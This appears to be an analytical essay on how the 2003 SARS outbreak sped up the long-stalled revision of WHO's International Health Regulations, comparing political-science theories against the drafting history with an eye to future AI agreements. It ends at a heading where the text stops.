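# Why the SARS outbreak broke the deadlock over international health law reform, and what it implies for AI agreements

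## The old health regulations, the SARS outbreak and the 2005 agreement

The International Health Regulations (IHR) are the binding rules of the World Health Organization (WHO) on the international spread of disease. They mainly cover what a government has to report when an outbreak begins on its territory, and how far other governments may restrict travellers and goods from that country. WHO's member states adopted one version in 1969 (the 1969 Regulations) and its replacement in 2005 (the 2005 Regulations).

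Replacing the old health regulations took ten years. In 1995 WHO's member states agreed that the rules no longer worked and asked for new ones, but WHO repeatedly missed its target dates. In 2003 a new disease, severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), spread from southern China to much of the world, and governments agreed on the new regulations within two years of the outbreak. Governments may likewise agree on binding rules for AI only after a serious incident. The lessons of SARS for AI depend on why agreement followed the outbreak.

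### The bargain in the 1969 Regulations

Before any common rules existed, a European country that feared cholera detained ships as it saw fit, and merchants paid for a different quarantine in every port. In 1851, twelve states each sent a doctor and a diplomat to Paris to negotiate shared rules. According to *Disease Diplomacy* (Davies, Kamradt-Scott and Rushton, 2015), the meeting lasted six months and failed, mainly because the delegates could not agree on how cholera spread. States concluded treaties from 1892 onwards, but by the 1940s there were so many, with such different memberships, that the US State Department complained that important trading states had joined only obsolete ones, or none.

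WHO's constitution, in force since 1948, lets the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's member states, adopt regulations on the spread of disease. These regulations bind every member state except those that expressly reject them. In 1951 the Assembly used this power to replace twelve older agreements with a single set of International Sanitary Regulations. It revised them in 1969 and renamed them the International Health Regulations.

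International health rules hardly changed in substance from the 1890s to the 1969 Regulations. *From International Sanitary Conventions to Global Health Security* (Fidler, 2005) traces the same two-part arrangement throughout this period. A state tells the others about outbreaks of certain listed diseases, and in return they restrict its trade and travel only as far as public health can justify.

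The 1969 text, published in the UN treaty series as WHO's *International Health Regulations* (1971), specified both what a country had to report and how far other countries could restrict its traffic in response. A health ministry had to notify WHO by telegram or telex within 24 hours of learning of a first case, then send the number of cases and deaths at least once a week. The measures the text permitted were "the maximum measures applicable to international traffic". A country could not require plague vaccination for entry, for example, or subject mail or newspapers to any health measure. The text also set out when an infected area could be considered free of disease. For human plague, this was at least twelve days after the last case, or twice the incubation period, provided that the disease had not spread to a neighbouring area and the authorities had kept up their precautions. A government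 that reported an outbreak could therefore work out, at least on paper, what restrictions it might face and roughly how long they would last.

### Why the bargain failed

Much of this was never put into practice. A government that reported an outbreak risked losing trade, and in exchange it got a promise of restraint from other governments, which faced no penalty for breaking it. As Davies and colleagues describe, governments often kept quiet because they expected embargoes on their people and goods or worried about their prestige. Those with the most disease to report had the most reason to keep quiet. Their fear of embargoes was reasonable, since importing countries routinely went beyond the permitted measures. This gave governments a reason not to report outbreaks, and their silence in turn gave importing countries a reason to keep exceeding the limits.

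All of this was already known in 1995. Fidler quotes a 1969 article by P. Dorolle in WHO's own journal that described the rules on notification and on maximum measures as "very often a dead letter". That same year, the Assembly renewed the same bargain under a new name.

WHO could do little when a government did not report an outbreak. It depended on official notifications, and under the 1969 text it could investigate an outbreak of a listed disease only "with the consent of the government concerned". Fidler finds only one case in WHO's history, cholera in Guinea in 1970, in which it published news of a reportable outbreak without notification from the affected state. WHO's Director-General admitted at the time that the rules did not support what he had done.

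The rules also covered few diseases, six in the 1951 version and four in the 1969 Regulations. In 1981, after smallpox was eradicated, the Assembly removed it from the list, which left cholera, plague and yellow fever, the three diseases that the delegates had discussed in Paris in 1851. For any other epidemic, the Regulations contained little more than a clause that barred ports and airports from turning away ships and aircraft free of the listed diseases, except in emergencies that gravely endangered public health.

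AIDS showed how weak the old Regulations were. They did not require states to report AIDS cases. When some governments began to demand AIDS-free certificates from travellers, WHO argued that this was illegal because the Regulations did not provide for such a document. Governments generally ignored the argument. Fidler thinks it was a bad argument anyway, because it would have barred countries from requiring a health document for any new disease, even if the science supported it.

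Hardly anyone wanted to add diseases to the list the Regulations covered, although this was the obvious way to repair them. WHO's legal counsel wrote in 1989 that nobody seemed to be seriously considering the idea. States were already ignoring their duties for the listed diseases and would probably have ignored any new ones. The rich countries had built the system to protect themselves and their trade, but they had lost interest in it because clean water, sanitation, vaccines and antibiotics had done far more for them than the Regulations had. WHO and the poorer countries were putting their effort into fighting disease at its source.

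A run of outbreaks in the early and mid-1990s, including cholera in Latin America, plague in India and Ebola in Zaire, revived the matter. In May 1995 the Assembly asked the Director-General to prepare a revision. It was first due in 1998, but by 2002 the target had slipped to 2004. Meanwhile, the WHO Secretariat, the organisation's staff under the Director-General, had already carried out much of the practical reform. Its Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN), formalised in 2000, was using unofficial sources to detect outbreaks while the Regulations still took no account of such sources.

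### The SARS outbreak

SARS began in the southern Chinese province of Guangdong in mid-November 2002. Braden, Dowell and colleagues (2013) note in *Progress in Global Surveillance and Response Capacity* that word of it took three months to reach WHO, partly because officials in the province were not open about it. Their silence did not breach the 1969 Regulations, which did not cover unknown respiratory diseases. In late February 2003 a doctor from Guangdong, already infected, spent one night on the ninth floor of the Hotel Metropole in Hong Kong. Investigators later connected 20 cases with that floor. Guests carried the virus to Toronto, Hanoi and Singapore, and a Hong Kong resident who had been visiting a friend at the hotel infected 143 people at a local hospital. In Hanoi a WHO doctor, Carlo Urbani, recognised that the disease was new and alerted his colleagues. WHO issued a global alert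 in March. Urbani caught the disease and died on 29 March.

With no vaccine, health authorities relied on isolating patients, tracing and quarantining their contacts, and enforcing strict infection control in hospitals. These measures worked, but there were setbacks in Toronto and Taipei. After WHO took Toronto off its list of affected areas on 14 May, the city relaxed its precautions, and unnoticed infections in hospital led to another 79 cases. In Taipei, one infected laundry worker set off an outbreak at a large hospital, and the authorities quarantined more than a thousand people. On 5 July, WHO announced in *Disease Outbreak News* (2003) that the last known chain of transmission, in Taiwan, had ended. WHO's *Summary of probable SARS cases* (2015) gives a final count of 8,096 probable cases and 774 deaths in 29 countries and areas, with Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan listed separately from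 mainland China.

Other totals are in circulation, such as the 8,427 cases and 813 deaths that CDC, the US public health agency, gave in July 2003, but the final WHO figures are the ones to use. Most of the difference in cases arose because Taiwan later discarded 325 of its own. In the WHO figures, more than a fifth of all patients were health workers. Mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan had about 92 per cent of the cases. Canada, with 251 cases and 43 deaths, was the only country outside Asia with more than 27 cases. Most of the governments that later approved the new rules therefore had little or no direct experience of SARS.

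### What the 2005 Regulations changed

In May 2003, with the outbreak still going on, the Assembly backed WHO's handling of it and called for the revision to be completed. WHO circulated a full draft in January 2004. The Intergovernmental Working Group, the body of member states that negotiated the final text, first met that November, with more than 500 delegates from over 150 countries. It needed two more sessions to reach agreement, on 14 May 2005. Hardiman (2012), writing as a WHO official in *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*, says the member states took control of the draft and changed every aspect of it. The Assembly adopted the revised regulations on 23 May 2005, and they came into force on 15 June 2007.

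| | 1969 Regulations | 2005 Regulations |
|---|---|---|
| What a state must report | Cases of the listed diseases (three after 1981) | Any event that may be a public health emergency of international concern |
| Deadline | 24 hours after learning of a first case | 24 hours after assessing the information |
| What WHO can act on | Reports from the government concerned | Unofficial reports as well, which WHO asks the government to verify |
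| Who can declare an international emergency | Nobody | The Director-General, with advice from an expert committee |
| Limits on other states' restrictions | Fixed maximum measures for each disease | WHO recommendations for the event; stricter measures need scientific justification |

The central concept in the new version is the "public health emergency of international concern", an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the international spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. It defines disease as any illness that could do people significant harm, "irrespective of origin or source". Fidler reads this as covering chemical and radiological hazards as well as germs, and accidents and deliberate release (the intentional spread of a dangerous agent) as well as natural outbreaks. Instead of checking a list of diseases, a government now assesses the event using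 a decision chart annexed to the Regulations and notifies WHO if the event may qualify. The Council of the EU text of the Regulations as amended in 2024 keeps this procedure and the 24-hour limit for notification. The 24 hours start only once the government has assessed the event, so a government that would rather not know can delay notification by assessing slowly.

That is one reason the provision on unofficial reports matters so much. Under the old rules, a government could keep an outbreak out of WHO's official records by not reporting it. Now WHO can take a newspaper story or a doctor's message to the government and ask for a response, so governments gain much less by staying silent. The provision also had some appeal for governments with nothing to hide, because internet rumours were already disrupting trade and somebody had to check which were true.

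The other half of the bargain survived in a weaker form. The old schedules of permitted measures could not carry over to a system that covers every serious event, because nobody can set maximum measures in advance for a disease that nobody has seen yet. Instead, the Director-General issues recommendations once an emergency exists. A country may go further, but it has to base the extra restrictions on scientific principles and evidence. There is still no penalty for ignoring this requirement.

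The 2005 Regulations added two duties that had little precedent in the older rules. States must build and maintain a minimum capacity to detect and respond to outbreaks throughout their territory, whereas the 1969 Regulations required little more than decent facilities at ports, airports and frontier posts. States must also respect human rights when they apply the Regulations.

### Five explanations

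Few people dispute that SARS had something to do with the timing. Fidler calls it the "tipping point" of the revision, and Braden and colleagues write that it added to the urgency of finishing. But SARS was several things at once: an economic shock, a scandal about concealment, and a conspicuous success for WHO. It also came between two other frights, the anthrax attacks of 2001 in the United States and the avian influenza outbreaks of 2004 in Asia. Any of these could have done the work, alone or together with the others. The candidate explanations are these:

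- SARS cost economies in Asia and Canada so much in lost travel and trade that governments came to see stronger rules as cheaper than another outbreak like it.
- China's early concealment damaged its standing abroad, and this taught China and the governments watching it that silence could now cost more than reporting.
- The H5N1 strain of avian influenza raised the prospect of a much deadlier pandemic, and governments wanted the new rules in place before it arrived.
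- After 2001 some governments, the United States above all, wanted better warning of a biological attack and saw the Regulations as a way to get it.
- The WHO Secretariat had the main proposals ready before 2003, showed during SARS that they could work, and used the attention to get them adopted.

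## Theories of how crises produce agreements, and how to test them

Each of the five explanations assumes something about how a crisis changes what governments will sign. Political scientists' theories of this differ over whether a crisis mainly draws attention to a proposal, changes governments' view of proper conduct, turns an issue into a matter of security, or makes the consequences of doing nothing worse.

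### Attention and ready proposals

The American political scientist John Kingdon set out the best-known theory in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe it as an account of policymaking under ambiguity, when people can see the same situation in more than one way. Kingdon described three separate streams: officials notice problems, specialists work on proposals, and elections and shifts in public mood change the politics. A policy window is a short period in which somebody can join the three streams.

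On Kingdon's account, as Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain, the steps of policymaking (noticing a problem, looking for solutions and choosing one) can come in any order. Most opportunities for policy change pass before anyone can use them. Attention often moves elsewhere before there is time to devise a solution, so advocates may have to prepare one before anyone powerful cares about the problem.

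The reform of the health regulations fits this theory fairly well, since the WHO Secretariat had been preparing proposals for years and SARS supplied the problem. But the theory was first developed to explain how issues reach the agenda, and Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) treats adoption as a separate step, in which decision makers choose one idea over its competitors and formally enact it. Reform reached the Assembly's agenda in 1995, so the question is why adoption took so long.

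The length of the supposed window is also hard to explain. The Assembly adopted the new text more than 22 months after WHO announced the end of the outbreak, so something must have kept the window open. It may have been the deadline. Davies and colleagues record that in May 2003 the Assembly asked for a text ready for adoption in May 2005. WHO had missed deadlines before, though.

Kingdon's theory is also very easy to apply after the fact. Anyone who knows that agreement followed SARS can call 2003 a policy window. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, attributes the theory's popularity to flexible concepts that suit most contexts, but also sees that flexibility as its weakness. It is more useful to derive claims from the theory that could turn out false, such as that the main proposals existed before the outbreak.

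Thomas Birkland, another American political scientist, studied the events that open windows, which he calls focusing events. They are sudden and fairly rare, they do harm or reveal that greater harm is possible, and the public learns of them at almost the same time as officials. SARS met the last condition only with WHO's global alert in March 2003. AIDS never had such a moment, and its toll built up over years, though it killed more than 2.1 million people in 2007 alone, according to figures in Rushton (2009), in *Global Governance Capacities in Health*.

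### Standards of conduct

In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) argue that a norm, which they define as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity", goes through a life cycle. First, advocates try to persuade states to accept a new standard. Once a critical mass of states has accepted it, the process reaches a tipping point and the remaining states join in a cascade, largely for the sake of their reputation. Finally, the standard becomes so familiar that states follow it without debate.

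Davies and colleagues, who apply this theory to the health regulations, put critical mass at about a third of states, or a smaller group whose refusal would defeat the purpose of the norm. WHO had 192 members, so a third was 64. SARS cases appeared in only 26 states, not counting Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. Even if SARS had converted all 26, at least 38 states without a case would also have had to accept the new standard to reach a third. Alternatively, a few critical states, above all China, may have mattered more than the number of states.

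Because nobody can observe a norm directly, Finnemore and Sikkink look for the explanations that governments feel obliged to give. When the United States explained why it had to keep using landmines in South Korea, it showed that it recognised an emerging norm against them, since otherwise it would not have needed to explain itself. They also insist that researchers measure a norm separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

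### Security and material interest

Securitization means presenting an issue as a security threat to justify urgent or unusual measures. Davies and colleagues trace the securitization of disease to American scientists, whose 1992 report for the US Institute of Medicine, *Emerging Infections*, warned the US government about new microbes. The WHO Secretariat took up the language and by 2001 was writing to the Assembly about "global health security".

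Presenting health problems as security threats worked better for some than for others. Rushton thinks governments treat a disease as a security matter when it is new, severe and fast-moving, and comes from abroad. They have generally not treated obesity or tobacco this way.

Fear for national security does not have to lead to cooperation. Davies and colleagues cite Stefan Elbe's work on antiviral stockpiles, which argues that a security framing can make states see each other as rivals for the same supplies. The Secretariat therefore had to persuade governments both that the threat was serious and that they could only meet it together. Binding health rules also do not always need a security argument. In May 2003, the Assembly that called for the Regulations to be completed also adopted a treaty on tobacco.

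According to the last theory, states act on material interest. They sign up to a rule when they expect to gain more from it than they would lose in money, trade and freedom of action. A crisis changes their decision by changing those expected gains and losses, and governments need not change their idea of what is proper.

### The dispute over SARS

Davies and colleagues argue that SARS tipped states into accepting new standards of conduct. Their best evidence is that almost every affected government reported its cases quickly during the outbreak, and other governments condemned China for concealment, though no rule required reporting. No affected government flatly refused to deal with WHO. By Finnemore and Sikkink's criteria, this behavior looks like the effect of a norm. Davies and colleagues add that the 2005 Regulations demanded so much, especially of poor countries, that material interests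 alone could not have led every state to agree.

Price-Smith (2009), in *Contagion and Chaos*, attributes the reform to economic interest. He thinks SARS ended "a decade of dithering" over the Regulations by changing how member states calculated their material interests. He also considers the result modest, an updated list of reportable diseases and a brief gain in authority for WHO. This understates the change, because the new text no longer limits the duty to report to listed diseases.

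The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Davies and colleagues quote Price-Smith's remark that "it was not the global sharing of norms" but states' concern for their material interests that led to the containment of SARS. They extend it to the adoption of the Regulations, but in his book the sentence is only about containment. Price-Smith does make an economic argument about the Regulations a page earlier, but he also grants that the epidemic reshaped the beliefs and norms of those who lived through it. David Heymann, who ran WHO's work on communicable diseases during the outbreak, also gives a mixed explanation. In his foreword to Fidler (2004), *SARS, Governance and the Globalization of Disease*, he attributes the early involvement of heads of state partly to the economic impact and partly to fear among their citizens.

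The claim that calculation could not have produced such demanding rules is also weak because governments lose little by accepting a heavy duty they do not expect to carry out. Nataliya Smyhora's 2015 review of Davies and colleagues faults the book for leaving interests out of its account of why states comply. She cites the book's figure that only 21 per cent of member states reported full compliance, and suggests that some governments had their own reasons to sign and then chose not to comply.

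### Whether "redefined interest" can be tested

In reply to the economic argument, Davies and colleagues accept that states followed their interests, but hold that SARS, as the Secretariat interpreted it for them, changed what states thought those interests were. Finnemore and Sikkink would probably approve, since they think it is a mistake to treat norms and rational calculation as opposites. In their view, advocates of a norm also calculate how to change what others want.

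"Redefined" can mean two things. Governments may have kept their old aims and learned that an outbreak hidden abroad could seriously harm them, or they may have acquired a new aim, to be the kind of state that reports outbreaks. Only the second reading contradicts Price-Smith, whose argument is compatible with governments learning about the danger. Davies and colleagues do not distinguish between the two. As a sign of changed expectations, they quote David Byrne, a former European health commissioner, who argued that collaboration is in every country's interest because infectious diseases potentially threaten every country. A government could have accepted that argument from interest without acquiring any new aim.

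The two readings lead to different expectations. If governments only learned a fact, we would expect their support for reform to rise with their exposure to trade and travel losses, and to weaken when openness about outbreaks becomes expensive for them. If they adopted a new aim, we would expect governments with little at stake to push for reform too, and a government caught hiding an outbreak to make excuses rather than claim a right to stay silent.

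How states behaved during SARS only partly distinguishes between these theories. Chinese officials hid cases for months, but according to Davies and colleagues they never claimed that WHO had no right to ask. This slightly favours the explanation that states had a new aim, although a government with something to hide has other reasons to avoid an argument about principle. Singapore reported its cases openly even though its economy depended on travel. But WHO officials deliberately rewarded such openness by not advising travellers to stay away, so reporting may also have served Singapore's economic interests.

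The reply can therefore be tested, as long as someone states beforehand what would count against it. Davies and colleagues do not always do this. They treat the Assembly's vote in May 2005 as formal proof that a critical mass of states had accepted the new norms, but that acceptance is also their explanation for the vote. Finnemore and Sikkink's rule about separate measurement is meant to prevent this circularity.

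### Four tests

The theories suggest four questions to ask about each of the five explanations:

- Did the cause come before the decision it explains? The decisions include the Assembly's call in May 2003 to finish the revision and the final agreement in May 2005. The avian influenza outbreaks of 2004 came too late to explain the call, but not the agreement.
- Was the cause absent while reform stalled? If it was already at work between 1995 and 2002, it could not break the deadlock by itself.
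- Did the states it affected push for reform? A cause has to act through particular governments or officials, and these should appear in the record asking for the change.
- Does the final text bear its mark? Negotiators who worried about a particular danger should have written something into the rules to deal with it.

Some answers are more conclusive than others. A cause that came after a decision cannot explain it, but one that was already present during the stalled years may still have mattered, either because it grew stronger later or because it only had an effect in combination with something else.

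The best way to tell the theories apart is to look at who pushed for the reform. If material interest drove it, the governments with the heaviest losses should have led. If standards of conduct had changed, support should have been broad even among governments that lost nothing. If the Secretariat's leadership was decisive, its officials should have led and governments followed.

Evidence from the agreement's text needs the most care. A provision can be attributed to SARS only if it was missing from drafts written before 2003. The shock may also have hurried governments into accepting terms already proposed, without changing the text. The text is therefore better evidence of why the rules took the form they did than of why governments agreed when they did.

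Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in the autumn of 2001. This was well before both decisions, so concern about bioterrorism passes the test of timing. But it explains the stalled years poorly. That concern peaked in late 2001 and 2002, and Davies and colleagues find that the revision still lacked momentum then. They note more interest from member states in 2001, but their evidence is a resolution that the Assembly passed in May, months before the first letter. The governments most worried about an attack also had another forum. In 2001, eight of them, including the United States, formed the Global Health Security Initiative with the European Commission to prepare for biological, chemical and radiological terrorism.

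The anthrax letters were therefore not enough to revive the revision, but they may have made some governments readier to act when SARS arrived. Testing this requires checking what those governments asked for in the negotiations and whether they got it.

### What a single case cannot settle

Several of the proposed causes were present together in 2003, and nobody can rerun that year with the economic losses but without the concealment, or with SARS but without a Secretariat that had proposals ready. So although the tests can rule out an explanation or show that it was not sufficient on its own, they cannot determine how much each of the remaining causes contributed.

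They also cannot show that SARS was necessary. The Assembly adopted the new Regulations only a year after the target date that WHO had set before the outbreak. Without SARS, WHO would probably have missed that date, because it had already slipped so often. But governments might still have reached agreement a few years later, perhaps under the threat of avian influenza, and the history of a single negotiation cannot rule that out.

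One success also cannot show how often shocks lead to agreement. SARS attracts study partly because new rules followed it. If Cairney and Zahariadis are right that most windows of opportunity close unused, shocks usually produce no agreement, and we cannot use SARS to estimate the odds that an AI incident would lead to a treaty.

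## What the draft texts show about the effect of SARS

Before WHO had heard of SARS, its proposals already contained most of what governments adopted in 2005, along with a plan to finish negotiating them that year. Fidler's "tipping point" therefore needs some qualification. We have to look for the outbreak's effect in what governments did with the proposals and the timetable afterwards.

### Syndromes instead of diseases, 1995 to 1999

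After the Assembly's request in May 1995, WHO called a meeting of experts for that December. The aim, according to WHO's *Revision of the International Health Regulations* (1998), was to adapt the rules to current traffic and trade and to emerging diseases. The experts kept the old purpose of maximum protection with minimum interference in traffic, but Fidler finds two new ideas in their report: governments should report syndromes (sets of symptoms) instead of three named diseases, and WHO should use reliable reports from other agencies and NGOs as well as from health ministries. The experts thought that "in this age of wide media coverage, nothing can be hidden".

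WHO put both ideas into a provisional draft, which it sent to member states in January 1998. The draft would have required governments to report five named syndromes, including acute respiratory syndrome, and others like them, if they were of urgent international importance. The signs of urgency included rapid spread in the community and a previously unrecognised syndrome. If governments had adopted this text on the original schedule, China would probably have had a legal duty to report the outbreak in Guangdong.

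The draft also dealt with excessive trade restrictions. WHO could not set maximum measures for every possible syndrome, so it required only that restrictions be based on a scientific assessment of the risk. A state that thought another's restrictions were excessive could take the dispute to a Committee of Arbitration and get a binding ruling.

Syndrome reporting failed when WHO tried it. WHO began a trial in some 22 countries in October 1997, before it had circulated the draft. Several countries were not ready to start on time, little information came back, and WHO ended the trial in March 1999. WHO's *Global health security* (2001), a paper for the Executive Board (the smaller body that advises the Assembly and carries out its decisions), says the idea was dropped because countries had found syndromes difficult to report and because a syndrome could not be linked to preset rules for controlling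 its spread. Haemorrhagic fever, for example, can be Ebola or yellow fever, which call for different precautions at a border, so a government that reported it would not have known what restrictions to expect. In April 1999, four years after the Assembly's request, the WHO Secretariat's *Revision and updating of the International Health Regulations* (1999) reported that the rules still needed extensive revision.

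### From syndromes to emergencies

By January 2000 WHO was leaning towards a duty to report every public health event of international importance, rather than going back to a list of diseases. The Board paper of January 2001 explained how this might work. A decision tree would help a government judge whether an event was urgent for other countries. WHO's alert network would supply further reports, which WHO would keep confidential until it had checked them with the country concerned. The network had investigated 745 reports since 1997. In two recent cases, unverified reports on the internet had caused countries severe financial losses before WHO helped to correct the reports.

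In May 2001 the Assembly backed this work in resolution WHA54.14, *Global health security* (2001). It supported the search for criteria to define a health emergency of international concern, and urged member states to help verify outbreak information and to name a contact point for the Regulations. Fidler reads the resolution as approval for WHO to use unofficial sources, but the wording is vaguer. It endorses collaboration with non-governmental and private partners without mentioning outbreaks that a government has failed to report. Still, the Assembly had accepted the central concept of the 2005 Regulations two years before SARS.

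WHO's *Global Crises* (2002), the fullest pre-outbreak statement of the reforms, contains ten proposals. Governments would notify WHO of any public health emergency of international concern. They would identify one by considering how serious and unexpected the event was, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it might lead to restrictions on travel or trade. They would keep a contact point open around the clock and build the capacity to detect and analyse outbreaks, possibly with a grace period for countries that could not yet do so. WHO could use unofficial information, and governments would have to answer its questions about it. WHO would have to help quickly when an outbreak occurred, follow a transparent process in issuing recommendations, and draw on a published list of possible measures. A permanent body would review how the rules were working.

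Other proposals in the set addressed an old reason for not reporting outbreaks, the fear that other countries would overreact. A government could tell WHO about an outbreak provisionally and in confidence. WHO would then recommend what other countries should do, in the hope of keeping their reactions in proportion. A government that had not involved WHO would lack this protection when the news came out. The Secretariat was trying to make reporting less harmful to a government than concealment, and had worked out this reasoning the year before SARS.

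*The World Health Organisation and the Challenges of Globalization* (Arai-Takahashi, 2004) matches nearly all of the ten proposals to an article or annex in the January 2004 draft, the first legal text after the outbreak. *Revision of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations* (Fidler, 2004) describes the same four questions in that draft, with a duty to notify WHO if the answer to any two was yes.

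### What appeared only after the outbreak

The table gives the earliest document in which each main provision appears, even if only as a proposal.

| Provision of the 2005 Regulations | First appearance | Before or after WHO learned of SARS |
|---|---|---|
| WHO can act on unofficial reports | Expert consultation, December 1995 | Before |
| Restrictions need a scientific basis, with no fixed limits for each disease | Draft of January 1998 | Before |
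| States report serious events of any kind, not listed diseases | Progress report, January 2000 | Before |
| Decision chart for governments | Board paper, January 2001 | Before |
| WHO recommends measures for each event | Board paper, January 2001 | Before |
| Rules extend to chemical and radiological hazards | Board paper, January 2001, as a possibility | Before |
| National contact point | Resolution WHA54.14, May 2001 | Before |
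| Minimum national capacity to detect and respond | *Global Crises*, 2002 | Before |
| Confidential early notification | *Global Crises*, 2002 | Before |
| Formal power to declare an international emergency | Draft of January 2004 | After |
| Committee that advises the Director-General on emergencies | Draft of January 2004 | After |
| Article on human rights | Draft of January 2004 | After |

The changes in the last three rows came after SARS, but not necessarily because of it. WHO was preparing a composite technical draft during 2002 and sent it out for review just as doctors were recognising the new disease. A provision that is missing from the 2002 proposals but present in January 2004 may therefore come from that draft rather than from the outbreak. The power to declare an emergency also had a forerunner in the 2002 proposals, under which WHO would warn other countries, and if necessary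 recommend measures, even when the affected government had not notified it.

The advisory committee is probably the clearest effect of SARS on the drafts. In 2002 WHO had proposed only a transparent process within the organisation. During the outbreak it issued travel advisories, which were public recommendations to postpone non-essential travel to named places. Fidler notes that its recommendations did not always match what it had proposed beforehand. Governments had seen WHO use this power, and a committee offered some protection against a hasty Director-General. But the first version was a weak check, because under the January 2004 draft, according to Arai-Takahashi, the members would have been senior health experts from within WHO.

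The evidence that SARS led to the human rights article is weaker. None of the ten proposals dealt with human rights, whereas the January 2004 draft required travellers' informed consent to vaccination and invasive examinations. The quarantines of 2003 may have prompted this requirement, but the drafts alone are not enough to confirm it.

The draft rules on enforcement did not get tougher after SARS, as we would expect them to have done if the outbreak had made governments want tougher rules. According to Fidler, the compulsory arbitration of the 1998 draft "quickly died". WHO still listed a Committee of Arbitration in 2002 but did not specify that its rulings would be binding. Under the January 2004 draft, a review committee could give an opinion on a dispute, but the opinion would bind the states involved only if they had agreed to that in advance. States could also choose to accept arbitration.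 The September 2004 draft kept the committee's role in disputes, but the chair of the negotiations removed it in January 2005. The January 2004 draft would also have prohibited various restrictions on traffic that WHO had not recommended, whereas the final Regulations let a country impose stricter measures than WHO recommends if it has scientific grounds.

### The plan of January 2003

WHO first hoped for adoption in 1998. In January of that year it moved the date to 1999, and in July to 1999 or 2000. In July 2000 it moved the target to 2003, and in early 2001 to May 2004 at the latest. That is the last target Fidler lists, and measured against it, the adoption in May 2005 looks a year late.

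But the Secretariat had already moved the date again. On 15 December 2002 it sent the Executive Board a new schedule in WHO's *Revision of the International Health Regulations* (2002). The technical draft would be ready by the end of the year and form the basis of a legal text. Regional meetings would follow in 2003, and a working group open to all member states could then settle the text for the Assembly of 2005. The 2001 timetable had not included such a global negotiation.

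In its resolution of 24 January 2003, WHO's *Revision of the International Health Regulations* (2003), the Board recommended that the Assembly establish an intergovernmental working group, and it gave 2005 as the year for adoption. WHO did not hear of the outbreak in Guangdong until February, so the Board planned the negotiation before the SARS alarm. The Secretariat's 24 March report to the Assembly, also titled *Revision of the International Health Regulations* (2003), repeated the schedule without mentioning SARS, although WHO had already issued its global alert.

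SARS first appeared in the text on 16 May, when the Director-General suggested additions to the Board's resolution in an addendum to that report. She wanted the Assembly to ask WHO to take account of unofficial reports, alert other countries when necessary, and send teams to study outbreaks on site. Before issuing an alert or sending a team, WHO would only have had to inform the government concerned.

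The Assembly adopted most of this on 28 May as resolution WHA56.28, under the title *Revision of the International Health Regulations* (2003). It kept the Board's wording on the working group and the 2005 date, and accepted the use of unofficial reports, now in plain terms. But it changed the two other powers. WHO could issue alerts only under criteria and procedures "jointly developed with Member States", and it would carry out on-the-spot studies in collaboration with national authorities. WHO's *Key step forward on International Health Rules* (2003), published the same day, announced that the resolution confirmed the organisation's authority to verify outbreaks and investigate them on the spot, but the resolution's wording was more guarded. In the middle of the outbreak, governments gave WHO explicit political backing and also limited what it could do without them.

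### The revision without SARS

The new Regulations met the last deadline WHO set before it learned of SARS. SARS therefore did not create that deadline, which may have kept the policy window open after the outbreak ended.

Fidler cites the two drafts, regional consultations and first negotiating session of 2004 as evidence that WHO was using the momentum from SARS. Yet the plan of December 2002 already included the consultations and the working group. The consultations were planned for 2003 but, according to WHO's *Revision of the International Health Regulations* (2004), took place between March and July 2004. SARS may even have slowed the drafting at first, because the revision team belonged to the WHO department for disease surveillance and response.

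SARS could still explain why the final date did not move again. WHO had already moved its target five times. At the end of 2002, completion was expected in nearly two and a half years, further away than in 1996, when it was expected in about two. By March 2003 the technical draft had also slipped from the end of 2002 to some time before May. After the outbreak the intermediate steps ran late again, but governments kept the end date and fitted three negotiating sessions into about six months.

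The 2005 date seems to have been more realistic than the earlier ones. WHO had set the first targets while it was still committed to syndrome reporting, which turned out not to work. By the end of 2002 it had settled on a different concept and was testing the decision chart with member states, and in January 2003 the Board backed a negotiation. But the working group could meet only if the Board agreed again in January 2004, after reviewing progress on the technical work. The Secretariat also wrote in March 2003 that the need for global meetings would depend on how much consensus the regional ones produced.

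SARS had a fairly small effect on the content of the reform, because governments would probably have negotiated over much the same proposals without it. The outbreak did speed up the negotiations, which would probably have finished some time after 2005 otherwise, but nobody can say how long after.

### Opposition or indifference?

Governments did not start negotiating until November 2004, so "deadlock" is misleading if it suggests that they had been negotiating before then and could not agree. For most of the previous decade, there was no current text to negotiate. WHO acknowledged in 2002 that no revised draft existed, and PAHO (2004), WHO's regional organisation for the Americas, described the January 2004 text as the first regulatory draft.

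Before the outbreak, few governments paid the revision much attention. In January 2002 the Director-General's office asked every member state to name a contact point, as the Assembly had urged, and a few months later 57 had replied, fewer than a third of the membership. By December 2002 only six had sent written comments on the proposals: Australia, Burkina Faso, China, Latvia, Turkey and the United States. No others had been added to the list by March 2003. Fidler (2004) adds that other disputes overshadowed the revision between 1998 and 2003, especially the one over drug patents and access to AIDS medicines. WHO's alert network was also working well without new rules, which Fidler thinks may have made the revision seem less urgent.

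Some states did take an interest in the revision. In 2002, 35 member states were working on it with WHO, and participants from about 70 had joined an electronic discussion. Technical problems also caused part of the delay. The syndrome trial took more than a year and left WHO without a central concept. A rule that covered every serious health event was likely to overlap with trade law, so WHO spent years checking that its proposals were compatible with the World Trade Organization's agreement on health-related trade measures. It described its talks with trade bodies as "complex and time consuming".

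Opposition explains less of the delay than indifference and technical trouble do. According to Fidler, the 1998 draft did not win wide approval among member states, and compulsory arbitration disappeared soon afterwards. But these papers show little sign of a bloc of governments holding up the whole revision.

After SARS, the number of governments that sent written comments rose from six to 46. Some of that increase would have happened anyway, because in 2004 governments had a complete legal text to comment on and WHO was asking for their views in every region. But the Assembly made its changes in May 2003, before that text existed, and those changes show that governments were paying close attention to how much power WHO would have.

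That attention also brought objections that few had bothered to raise before. In WHO's *Review and approval of proposed amendments to the International Health Regulations* (2005), the chair of the negotiations reported "overwhelming support" for the general approach of the September 2004 draft, but governments needed two more sessions, in February and May, to agree on the text.

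## Comparison with earlier outbreaks that did not produce new rules

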